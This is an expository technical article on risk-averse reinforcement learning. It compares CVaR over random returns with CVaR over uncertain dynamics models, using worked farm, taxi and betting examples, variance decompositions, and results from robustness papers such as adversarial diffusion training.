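# CVaR over uncertain dynamics models versus CVaR over random returns

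## Model error, random outcomes and the average of the worst cases

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses rewards to learn a policy, a rule for making a sequence of decisions. The usual aim is the highest average reward, but a policy with a high average can still sometimes do very badly. A popular remedy is to optimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead, which is the average of only the worst outcomes, say the worst tenth. A policy can do badly because of bad luck or because it was trained using a wrong model of its environment. One can take a CVaR over the luck, over the possible models, or over some mixture of the two, and the resulting policies differ.

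The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward at each step. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, uses pest control on a farm as an example. The state covers the pest population and the weather, the action is which pesticide to spray and how much, and the reward is the crop yield minus the cost of the pesticide. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually based only on the current state. The return is the total reward in one episode, which is one year in the farm example. Often a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 shrinks later rewards, so the return is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$.

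The farmer doesn't know the true transition rule, so someone has to estimate it from records. The estimate is a dynamics model. The simplest way to make one is to count outcomes. If a mild pesticide cleared a heavy infestation in 8 of 10 recorded attempts, its estimated probability of success is 0.8. A planner can then use the model to simulate thousands of seasons without risking real crops, and keep the policy that does best. But if the true probability is 0.5, a policy that relies on the mild pesticide can look excellent in simulation and lose crops in the field. Searching for the best simulated policy tends to select policies that benefit from such errors in the model.

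### Bad luck and a bad model

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with an automated taxi service designed to keep journeys short. At the start of each day, there is epistemic uncertainty, or doubt about which model is true, because it is unclear how busy the roads are. The taxis reduce this uncertainty by driving around. Random delays at traffic lights and pedestrian crossings create aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however accurate the model of the city is. The direct route through the centre is fastest on average, but it occasionally takes extremely long, when heavy traffic and a run of red lights coincide.

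A late passenger cannot tell whether the traffic or the lights caused the delay. The distinction matters to the operator because more data reduces uncertainty about the traffic but not about the lights. The two kinds of uncertainty also repeat differently. On Petrik's farm, the weather is aleatoric and the pests' response to the pesticide is epistemic. Petrik notes that this response is unknown but does not change, so a pesticide that does not work fails every year, while the weather is drawn anew each year.

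The line between model error and random outcomes is partly the modeller's choice. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the class of models and the input features. For example, a traffic light looks random to a model that has no clock, but a model given the time of day can learn the light's schedule.

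### Putting numbers on doubt about the model

Bayesian methods express epistemic uncertainty as a probability distribution over models. The distribution before any data is observed is called the prior. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, in which each model's probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed data under that model.

The mild pesticide either succeeds or fails, so a Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about its success probability. A uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and updating it means adding the counts of successes and failures to the two parameters. Eight successes and two failures give Beta(9, 3), with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.12, so many values besides the observed 0.8 are plausible, including 0.6. With 80 successes in 100 attempts, the mean is 0.79 and the standard deviation is 0.04, a third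 of what it was. The success probability is now less uncertain, but the outcome of the next spraying is about as uncertain as before, because it still fails roughly one time in five.

When there are more than two possible next states, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta and has one parameter per next state. The update again adds the observed counts to the parameters. Starting each parameter at 1 is a common default when there is no prior knowledge, according to *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026). If the pests vanished 6 times, dwindled 3 times and stayed put once, the parameters go from 1, 1, 1 to 7, 4, 2, and the average probabilities are 7/13, 4/13 and 2/13. Each pair of state and action has its own Dirichlet, and drawing once from each gives a complete dynamics model. If a pair has no recorded attempts,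 its posterior is the prior. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, still use this scheme for problems with discrete states. A planner can also treat the posterior as part of the state, a construction called the Bayes-adaptive MDP that *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits to Duff (2002).

Counting does not work when states are continuous, as with the joint angles of a robot, and the dynamics model is a neural network. The exact posterior over a network's weights can be computed only in the simplest cases. The usual substitute is an ensemble of several networks, commonly five, trained independently on the data from different random initial weights. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The average of the variances is used to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the means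 is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

A deep ensemble is a rough substitute for a Bayesian posterior. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) points out that deep ensembles do not converge to the true posterior even with infinitely many members, though in practice they beat several approximations that are more firmly grounded in Bayesian theory. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) fit ensembles and Bayesian posteriors into one family of optimisation problems over probability distributions. In their account, a standard ensemble lacks the strictly convex objective that would give it a single well-defined target. Agreement among five networks is therefore evidence about the model, but it does not provide a calibrated probability.

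### Between the average and the worst case

Maximising the expected return makes sense when someone repeats a decision many times and the good and bad results can offset each other. In *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, Royset (2022) lists cases where it does not, such as a Mars landing, which happens once, and a driverless car, which has to perform well nearly every time. Maximising the worst-case return instead ignores probabilities, and if returns follow a normal distribution, the worst case is minus infinity for every policy. Even in the taxi example, a planner who assumes a jam on every road and a red at every light discards most of the available information about the routes. People therefore want a criterion that they can adjust between the expected return and the worst case.

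A first candidate is the value at risk (VaR), the return that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Write $Z$ for the return and $F(z)$ for the probability that $Z$ is at most $z$. Then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : F(z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

VaR does not measure how large losses get beyond its threshold. Royset gives an example using 100,000 simulated values for earthquake damage in greater Vancouver over 50 years. A tenth of them exceed 4.39 billion Canadian dollars, and the average of that worst tenth is 28.92 billion.

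CVaR is this average. In terms of returns,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du .$$

Ten equally likely seasons on the farm have profits, in thousands of dollars, of 12, 11, 10, 10, 9, 8, 8, 6, 2 and −16. The mean is 6. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the VaR is 2, and the CVaR is the average of the two worst seasons, (−16 + 2)/2 = −7. If the farm loses 160 instead of 16 in the worst season, the VaR stays at 2 and the CVaR drops to −79.

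If the level does not match a whole number of outcomes, the last outcome counts only in part. The worst quarter of ten seasons is two and a half seasons, so the third-worst counts half: (−16 + 2 + 3)/2.5 = −4.4. Petrik warns against simply averaging every return at or below the VaR, which is correct for continuous distributions but here would count three full seasons and give −2.7.

There is an equivalent formula that avoids finding the VaR first, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

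$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_z \left\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, z - Z)\big] \right\}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.2$ and $z = 2$, the average shortfall below 2 is 1.8. Dividing by 0.2 gives 9, and 2 − 9 is again −7. This version is useful for optimisation because it needs only an ordinary expectation, which can be estimated from samples.

Throughout this section, $\alpha$ is the fraction of outcomes that goes into the average. A smaller $\alpha$ is more cautious. At $\alpha = 1$ the CVaR is the expected return, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. Several papers use $1-\alpha$ instead, mostly ones from finance and operations research that work with losses. For example, Royset's "0.9-superquantile" of a loss is the CVaR of the return at level 0.1, with the sign reversed. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability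 Distributions*, also use this convention, as does *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026). Formulas in this convention have a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$ where the formulas above have $1/\alpha$. Someone who copies a level of 0.95 without converting it will average over 95% of outcomes instead of 5%, which is hardly cautious.

The choice of level $\alpha$ can determine which option is preferred. In another of Royset's examples, a firm chooses between two uncertain costs, the first uniform between −1.5 and 1 and the second uniform between −8 and 2, where a negative cost is income. On average the second is far better, with an income of 3 against 0.25. Over the worst fifth of outcomes, however, the second costs 1 on average and the first only 0.75. The preference changes at $\alpha$ of about 0.27.

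### The normal formula and the dual form

For a normally distributed return with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mu - \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $z_\alpha$ is the point with a fraction $\alpha$ of the distribution below it. The derivation is short. The slope of $\varphi$ at $x$ is $-x\varphi(x)$, so the integral of $x\varphi(x)$ up to $z_\alpha$ is $-\varphi(z_\alpha)$, and dividing by the tail's probability $\alpha$ turns the integral into an average. At $\alpha = 0.1$, $z_\alpha$ is −1.282 and the density there is 0.1755, which puts the CVaR 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. This distance between the expected return and the CVaR is the margin. Under the normal formula it is proportional to $\sigma$, so whatever shrinks $\sigma$ shrinks the caution with it.

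Real returns are often lopsided, and then the formula can be badly off. The ten farm seasons have a standard deviation of 7.81:

| Level $\alpha$ | $\varphi(z_\alpha)/\alpha$ | CVaR from the normal formula | CVaR of the ten seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.798 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.400 | −4.9 | −7 |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | −7.7 | −16 |

The formula is too gloomy at the mild level and far too cheerful at the cautious one, where it misses half of the loss.

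CVaR also has a second description, the dual form. It is the lowest expected return that an adversary can produce by reweighting the outcomes, when no weight may exceed $1/\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha},\ \ \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1 .$$

With the ten seasons and $\alpha = 0.2$, the cap is 5, so the adversary can raise the probability of any season from 0.1 to at most 0.5. The most damaging choice puts half of the probability on −16 and half on 2, which again gives an expected return of −7. Godbout and Durand (2025) describe $1/\alpha$ as a perturbation budget in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. At $\alpha = 1$ the adversary can change nothing, and the budget grows as $\alpha$ falls. Because the weights multiply existing probabilities, an outcome with probability zero stays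 at zero.

Royset explains the equivalence with two characters. Mr. Averse trusts the probabilities but dislikes bad outcomes, so he compares CVaRs. Ms. Ambiguous does not mind risk but distrusts the probabilities, so she computes an expectation under the worst reweighting within the cap. They always reach the same number. Whether a policy with a good CVaR is also safe against a wrong dynamics model depends on which probabilities the reweighting can change.

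### Once for the episode or again at every step

A static risk measure applies CVaR once, to the whole return. It is easy to interpret, but the best policy may depend on the history, because the rewards already collected affect which continuations put the total return in the worst fraction.

A nested risk measure applies CVaR at every step, to the immediate reward plus the risk-adjusted value of everything after it. This restores the step-by-step recursion that most planning algorithms depend on and keeps the ranking of future outcomes consistent over time. However, Rojas and Lee (2025) concede in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that the resulting number is typically hard to interpret.

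Static and nested CVaR can differ greatly even in a tiny problem. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with an independent 10% chance of losing 10 and otherwise no reward, and set $\alpha = 0.1$. The worst tenth of episodes consists of the 1% that lose 20 and another 9% that lose 10, so the static CVaR is −11. In the nested calculation, the second step has a CVaR of −10. Adding the worst tenth of the first step, also −10, gives −20, an outcome with a 1% probability. Petrik also points out a stranger defect, which is that two policies with the same distribution of returns can have different nested CVaRs.

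## Deciding which uncertainty the CVaR is taken over

CVaR can be computed for any random quantity, so someone planning with an uncertain dynamics model has to choose which quantity to use. It could be the return under a single best-guess model, the expected return as the model varies, or the return as both the model and the random outcomes within it vary. These choices can lead to different decisions even about whether to accept a simple bet. Unless stated otherwise, the risk measures here are static.

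### Four objectives in one notation

Let $M$ be a dynamics model drawn from the posterior, and $G$ the return of an episode that a given policy plays in that model. Let $\hat M$ be a point estimate, usually the posterior mean. Return CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G \mid M=\hat M\big).$$

It protects against bad luck in a world where $\hat M$ is correct, and it ignores every other model in the posterior. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as the usual setting of risk-averse MDPs. Their own framework does the reverse. It averages over luck and applies the risk measure to doubt about the model, which for CVaR gives epistemic CVaR:

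$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{M}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]\big).$$

The superscript means that $\alpha$ is now a fraction of models. The planner computes the expected return in each plausible model and averages the lowest tenth of them. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) describes this as performance on the "least likely" models, which is misleading because its formula selects the models with the lowest expected returns, and those can be quite plausible. Other papers, including *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020), call the approach soft robustness.

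Epistemic CVaR ignores the randomness of returns within each model. It treats a model in which every episode returns 10 as equal to one in which episodes return 110 or −90 with equal probability, because both average 10. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis think this suits applications such as autonomous driving, where they consider the system nearly deterministic and attribute most of the uncertainty to missing information. In *RASR*, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) consider it problematic to be cautious about the model but indifferent to the randomness of returns.

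Pooled CVaR draws a model from the posterior, plays an episode in it, and looks at the worst fraction of all such episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G), \qquad M\sim\text{posterior},\quad G\sim M.$$

Pooled CVaR protects against bad outcomes whatever their cause, but it cannot treat the causes differently. Rigter and colleagues proved a version of the dual form for this case, in which an adversary can make both bad models and bad luck within each model more likely, as long as the product of the two factors is at most $1/\alpha$. Restricting the adversary to changing the probabilities of models gives epistemic CVaR, so at the same level pooled CVaR is never higher than epistemic CVaR.

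Layered CVaR has a separate level for each source, $\alpha$ for luck and $\beta$ for models:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta^{M}\big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G\mid M)\big).$$

The planner computes the return CVaR inside every plausible model and then averages the worst fraction $\beta$ of the results. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues call this composite risk in *SENTINEL* (2021). Han, He and Liu illustrate it in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) with a policymaker who cares about the poorest 5% of earners but does not know the income distribution. The pooled objective blends all the plausible distributions into one and averages its bottom 5%. The layered objective, with $\beta = 0.5$, finds the average income of the bottom 5% under each distribution and then averages the worse half of those results. Han and colleagues prefer the layered objective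 because it is easier to interpret. However, it ignores improvements in models outside the worst fraction $\beta$.

Layered CVaR is often, but not always, the most pessimistic of the four at equal levels. Suppose one model, with posterior probability 0.9, has a 1% chance of losing 100 and otherwise returns 0. The only other model always loses 11. With both levels at 0.1, the models' return CVaRs are −10 and −11, and the layered value is −11. The pooled value is −19 because the worst tenth of all episodes includes every loss of 100. Unlike CVaR, the entropic risk measure, which weights returns exponentially, gives the same value whether one applies it in layers or all at once. Hau and colleagues use this property.

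### A bet played a hundred times

Suppose a gambler must decide in advance whether to play 100 rounds of a bet that pays +1 or −1. The win probability $p$ is unknown but the same in every round. After five wins and three losses, a uniform prior becomes a Beta(6, 4) posterior, with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.148. Declining the bet returns 0, so a cautious gambler plays only if the chosen objective is positive. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the normal formula puts the CVaR 1.755 standard deviations below the mean.

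For a known $p$, the expected return is $100(2p-1)$ and the variance is $400p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.6$ these are 20 and 96, so the standard deviation is 9.8. Subtracting the margin of 17.2 from the expected return gives a return CVaR of about +2.8, so the gambler accepts.

For epistemic CVaR, the random quantity is the expected return $200p - 100$. Its mean is 20, the same as in the other calculation, and its standard deviation is 200 times that of $p$, or 29.5. Subtracting the margin of 51.8 from the mean gives an epistemic CVaR of about −31.8, so the gambler refuses.

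Pooled CVaR needs the variance of $G$ when $p$ and the luck vary together. Within one model, the definition of variance gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G^2\mid M] = \mathrm{Var}(G\mid M) + \big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]\big)^2 .$$

Averaging both sides over the posterior gives $\mathbb{E}[G^2]$ on the left. Now subtract $(\mathbb{E}[G])^2$, the square of the average of $\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]$. The left side becomes the variance of $G$, and the last term on the right becomes the variance of the conditional means:

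$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid M)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid M]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

In the bet, the aleatoric term is $400\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = 87.3$ and the epistemic term is $40{,}000\,\mathrm{Var}(p) = 872.7$. The total variance is 960, and the standard deviation is 31.0. The pooled CVaR is about −34.4. It is close to the epistemic CVaR because uncertainty about $p$ accounts for 91% of the variance.

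We can roughly estimate the layered CVaR by assuming the noise is the same under every $p$ as it is at 0.6. Each model's return CVaR is then 17.2 below its expected return, so the two margins add up to 69.0. With both levels at 0.1, the layered CVaR is about −49.

The Beta tail gives an exact check of the epistemic CVaR. The probability that $p$ is at most $x$ equals the probability of at least six successes in nine trials that each succeed with probability $x$, which is 10% at $x = 0.4006$. The average of $p$ below that point is 0.331, compared with 0.341 from the normal formula, so the exact epistemic CVaR is $200 \times 0.331 - 100$, or about −33.8. Summing the exact distributions of the number of wins gives the other values.

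| Objective, levels 0.1 | Normal formula | Exact | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return CVaR at $p=0.6$ | +2.8 | +2.7 | accept |
| Epistemic CVaR | −31.8 | −33.8 | refuse |
| Pooled CVaR | −34.4 | −36.4 | refuse |
| Layered CVaR | −49.0 | about −50 | refuse |

The normal formula is slightly too optimistic in every row, mostly because Beta(6, 4) has a longer tail toward low win probabilities, but it leads to the right decision each time. The acceptance in the first row looks odd because the posterior puts a 25% probability on $p$ being below one half.

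Averaging the return CVaR over all plausible models does not fix this. In the bet, the average is about +3.7, which is more favourable than the point estimate. Eriksson and colleagues tested such an average, which they call additive risk, on mixtures of 100 normal distributions with random means and variances. It understated the risk in the pooled data, especially at levels of 0.5 and below, and the layered CVaR came closer. An objective that uses an ensemble is risk-averse about the model only if it gives extra weight to the bad members.

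### What the variance split measures

The split is also a useful diagnostic before choosing an objective. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, compute it for finite-state MDPs. They sample transition rules from a Dirichlet posterior and solve linear equations for the exact mean and variance of the return under each. The aleatoric term is the average of the variances, and the epistemic term is the variance of the means.

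How much of the total variance counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on how it is split, though. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to predict quantiles of the return. They count disagreement about each quantile as epistemic and the spread of the averaged quantiles as aleatoric. Suppose one model predicts returns of ±1 with equal chances and an equally plausible one predicts ±3. The total variance is 5. Splitting it by model makes all of it aleatoric, since both means are zero, but splitting it by quantile makes 4 aleatoric and 1 epistemic.

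Like the split by models, epistemic CVaR doesn't capture uncertainty about the size of the noise. It is zero in this example, although the gambler doesn't know whether the stakes are 1 or 3. Layered CVaR does reflect this uncertainty.

Clements and colleagues also warn against using the spread of a single network's predictions to estimate how random the returns are, because unfamiliar inputs can distort that spread. In a small grid world with a windy cliff edge, an agent that penalised the spread of one network's predictions took longer to settle on the safe route and fell off more often while learning than an agent that compared two networks.

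### The same bet played once

Now suppose the gambler plays a single round. The pooled probability of winning is

$$\Pr(\text{win}) = \int_0^1 p\,f(p)\,dp = \mathbb{E}[p] = 0.6,$$

where $f$ is the posterior density. The width of the posterior has dropped out. Pooled CVaR and return CVaR at $p = 0.6$ now describe the same distribution, so they agree at every level. At $\alpha = 0.1$ both are −1, since a loss has a probability of 0.4. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the worst half consists of that 0.4 and another 0.1 of wins, and both are −0.6.

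The CVaR over returns would be the same if $p$ were known to be exactly 0.6, or if the coin had a 0.6 probability of being one that always wins and a 0.4 probability of being one that always loses. Epistemic CVaR distinguishes these beliefs. At level 0.1, it is +0.2 for the known coin, −0.34 for Beta(6, 4), and −1 for the coin that always gives the same result. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the general point that epistemic uncertainty is "averaged out" when predictions are averaged over the posterior.

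The difference reappears over longer sequences. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two agents predicting coin tosses. The first is sure that the coin lands heads two times in three. The second thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Their predictions for one toss are identical, but the probability of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 for the first agent and 1 in 3 for the second. In the gambler's case, a loss in the first round raises the probability of a loss in the second from 0.40 to 0.45, because it is evidence that $p$ is low. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same idea to image labels, where distinguishing an ambiguous image from too little training data requires a joint prediction for two labels rather than a prediction for one.

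A planner that applies pooled CVaR separately to each step's next state therefore gets no protection from the posterior's width, because every step uses only the mean model unless the planner also updates the posterior along the way.

### Long horizons and repeated use

Over $H$ rounds with one fixed $p$, the variance split becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = 4H\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + 4H^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

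Luck is independent between rounds given $p$, so its variances add and the first term grows as $H$. An error in $p$ is the same in every round, so its effect on the total return grows as $H$ and the variance of that effect grows as $H^2$.

| Rounds | Noise variance | Model variance | Share from the model | Return CVaR | Pooled CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 9% | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 50% | −3.4 | −5.3 |
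| 100 | 87 | 873 | 91% | +2.8 | −34.4 |
| 1,000 | 873 | 87,273 | 99% | +145.6 | −321 |

The CVaR values come from the normal formula at level 0.1, except the single-round value, which is exact. Return CVaR turns positive at about 74 rounds and keeps rising, while pooled CVaR falls as rounds are added. A gambler who uses return CVaR therefore finds the bet more attractive as the amount at stake if $p$ is wrong grows.

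The two variances are equal at ten rounds because the Beta parameters sum to ten. For a Beta posterior, the ratio of $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ to $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is always the sum of its parameters, which is the number of observations, including the prior's. This suggests comparing roughly how many times the policy will rely on an uncertain probability before anyone revises it with the number of observations behind it. If the uses outnumber the observations, uncertainty about the model probably accounts for most of the variance in the total return, and return CVaR is measuring the smaller risk. The equality is exact only for bets like this one, but the different growth rates apply whenever the same error shifts the expected reward in every round.

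Repeated deployment also counts as a long horizon. A firm that runs one policy for a thousand short episodes, or on a thousand machines at once, repeats the same model error in all of them. Applying pooled CVaR to each episode separately is close to the single-round case and captures almost none of the risk from this repetition, so the firm should apply it to the total return over the whole deployment. Horizon length matters less with epistemic CVaR. In the bet, expected return is proportional to the number of rounds, so the decision is the same for one round as for a thousand.

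An experiment by Rigter and colleagues shows the effect in a betting game of only six rounds. A player starts with 10 units of money and may stake up to 10 in each round. The prior on the win probability is Beta(10/11, 1/11), which has a mean of 0.91. If the win probability is fixed at that mean, six straight losses happen about once in 1.8 million games. Under the prior they happen in 1.9% of games, because the player may be in a game that is almost always lost. The researchers optimised CVaR at level 0.03 and tested the policies on 2,000 games drawn from the prior. The policy planned on the mean model had a CVaR of 0, meaning that it lost everything in the worst 3% of games, while their pooled planner had a CVaR of 9.98. At level 0.2 the mean-model policy did not clearly do worse, with a CVaR of 19.3 against 20.1, a gap no larger than the standard errors.

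Those players could also change their stakes as they learned, unlike the gambler who commits to all 100 rounds. Being able to stop after a bad start would limit the losses from a low $p$.

### Drawing a fresh model at every step

A simulator can accidentally remove the persistent model error by redrawing the model at every step. Benyamine and colleagues distinguish static transition rules, where one model is drawn and kept, from resampled ones, where every step gets an independent draw. In the 100-round bet, drawing a fresh $p$ from Beta(6, 4) in each round makes every round an independent bet with a win probability of 0.6. The total return then has exactly the same distribution as under the point-estimate model, so pooled CVaR returns to +2.8. Epistemic CVaR also rises, from −31.8 to about +14.8, because the errors in the 100 draws mostly cancel out and the model variance falls from 872.7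 to 8.7. The bet is now acceptable under both objectives, although we know no more about $p$ than before.

The same thing happens in a full MDP. The probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities. If the draws are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages, so every trajectory has the same probability as under the posterior-mean model. Hau and colleagues likewise prove that, for the entropic risk measure, their objective with resampled models reduces to risk-averse planning in the mean model. They chose resampling because it is easier to optimise, and they leave static models to future work.

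Resampling can even change the expected return. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process pays 1 per step until it ends, with a discount factor of one half. After each step it continues with an unknown probability, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The expected return is $2\ln 2$, about 1.39, if the probability is drawn once and kept, but only 4/3, about 1.33, if it is redrawn at each step, because there are no longer occasional processes that almost never end.

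Neural-network ensembles raise the same choice. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, simulate trajectories with an ensemble of five networks. In one variant, each trajectory switches to a random network at every step. In another, it keeps one network throughout. Only the second lets errors compound and allows the variance split, because each trajectory belongs to one model. On their four benchmark tasks, how trajectories were simulated mattered little compared with the type of model. But their planner maximises average reward, so this is weak evidence about an objective that depends on the tail.

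Redrawing the model also differs from reapplying the risk measure at every step. Under nested epistemic CVaR, each round counts as a loss of 0.338, the average loss in the worst tenth of models. Over 100 rounds the total is −33.8, which equals the static value for a persistent $p$. Han and colleagues reapply both layers at every step. With both levels at 0.1, their scheme would count every round of this bet as a certain loss, for a total of −100.

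Resampling is right when the probabilities change independently from step to step, as the weather on a farm might. For a fixed but unknown fact, such as how pests respond to a pesticide, a simulator should draw one model and keep it for as long as the policy is in use. The table assumes a simulator of this kind.

| Objective | Question it answers | Situation it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Return CVaR | How bad are the unlucky episodes if the estimated model is right? | Plentiful data, real randomness, and few uses of the policy relative to the data |
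| Epistemic CVaR | How low is the expected return in the worst plausible models? | Long or repeated use, where luck averages out and model error does not |
| Pooled CVaR | How bad are the worst outcomes, whatever the cause? | One total that matters, such as the result of a whole deployment, with no need to separate the causes |
| Layered CVaR | How bad are the unlucky episodes in the worst plausible models? | Unlucky episodes that must stay tolerable even if the model is wrong, with a separate level of caution for each source |

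## Checking whether return CVaR protects against a wrong model

Return CVaR is computed with a single dynamics model, but researchers also use it to protect against errors in that model. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) describes the link between CVaR and robustness to modelling errors as well established. The link is a theorem, but it doesn't cover several of the most common modelling errors.

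### An adversary with a budget

In the dual form of CVaR, an adversary reweights outcomes by up to a factor of $1/\alpha$. For return CVaR, an outcome is a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. A trajectory's probability is a product of transition probabilities, so changing the transition probabilities also reweights the trajectories.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned this observation into an equivalence. Their adversary multiplies the model's probability for the transition at step $t$ by a factor $\delta_t$. The new probabilities must still sum to one in every state, and along every trajectory the factors must satisfy

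$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The lowest expected return this adversary can produce is the return CVaR at level $\alpha$. A policy with a return CVaR of 50 therefore earns at least 50 on average in every environment the adversary can build.

One half of the proof is immediate. The factors along a trajectory multiply into a single weight, which averages 1 and never exceeds $1/\alpha$, so the dual form allows it. For the other half, take the worst trajectory weight $\xi$ and a policy without random actions. At each step, let the adversary set

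$$\delta_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\xi \mid \text{history up to step } t]}{\mathbb{E}[\xi \mid \text{history up to step } t-1]}.$$

When we multiply these ratios together, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving only $\xi$. Each ratio may depend on the whole history.

In the earlier two-step episode, where each step has a 10% chance of losing 10, the adversary's budget at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 10. The adversary can use all of it on the first step, raising its chance of a loss from 10% to 100%. The second step keeps its 10% chance, so the expected return is −10 − 1 = −11, which is the static CVaR. Chow and colleagues track how much of the budget has been used by changing the level. After a transition whose probability rose by a factor $\xi$, the rest of the episode continues at level $\alpha\xi$. Here that level is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, where CVaR is the plain expectation. This method is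 correct for a fixed policy, but it has defects when used to choose the policy.

Osogami had earlier proved, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012), that nested CVaR equals the worst expected return when an adversary can multiply each transition probability by up to $1/\alpha$, with a new budget at every step. In the two-step episode, this adversary makes both losses certain, which gives the nested value of −20. Chow and colleagues consider this assumption very conservative and present the shared budget as more realistic, since not everything goes wrong at once.

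The full version of *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* also tests the idea on a path-planning problem, where a route is planned on one map and then run on perturbed maps. At $\alpha = 0.11$ the CVaR policy failed in 5 of 400 runs, while the policy that maximised expected return failed in more than 120. The theorem may not explain this difference, because a perturbed map can contain transitions that the original map ruled out, and the adversary cannot create those. The CVaR policy may have failed less often because its route kept its distance from known obstacles, which left some room when the obstacles moved.

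### Training on deliberately unlucky trajectories

Foffano and colleagues build the adversary into a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by removing noise in many small steps. Their network generates ten-step trajectories from real starting states. At each denoising step, they push the states towards a lower predicted return. With $N$ denoising steps, each push can contribute at most a factor of $(1/\alpha)^{1/N}$, which keeps the product within the CVaR budget. The policy trains on these trajectories and gathers new data in the real environment, and then the cycle repeats.

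Foffano and colleagues trained on five simulated control tasks with fixed physics, for 1.5 million steps each, and then changed the physics. They varied body mass, friction and gravity for the Hopper and HalfCheetah robots, and mass and friction for Walker. They varied motor strength for the Reacher arm, and the two masses and gravity for a pendulum on a cart. In most of these tests their method matched or beat six alternatives.

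The most informative comparison is with PolyGRAD, the diffusion method they extended, because it lacks the adversarial push. The table gives average returns under the original physics, with one standard error. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no dynamics model.

| Task | Adversarial diffusion | PolyGRAD | PPO with a CVaR constraint | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,280 ± 14 | 3,347 ± 52 | 2,596 ± 298 | 2,999 ± 432 |
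| HalfCheetah | 4,126 ± 247 | 3,879 ± 626 | 2,173 ± 423 | 2,408 ± 546 |
| Walker | 4,358 ± 187 | 3,489 ± 457 | 2,164 ± 511 | 1,894 ± 349 |
| Reacher | −3.97 ± 0.13 | −4.48 ± 0.13 | −6.06 ± 0.32 | −5.17 ± 0.57 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 980 ± 20 | 1,000 ± 0 |

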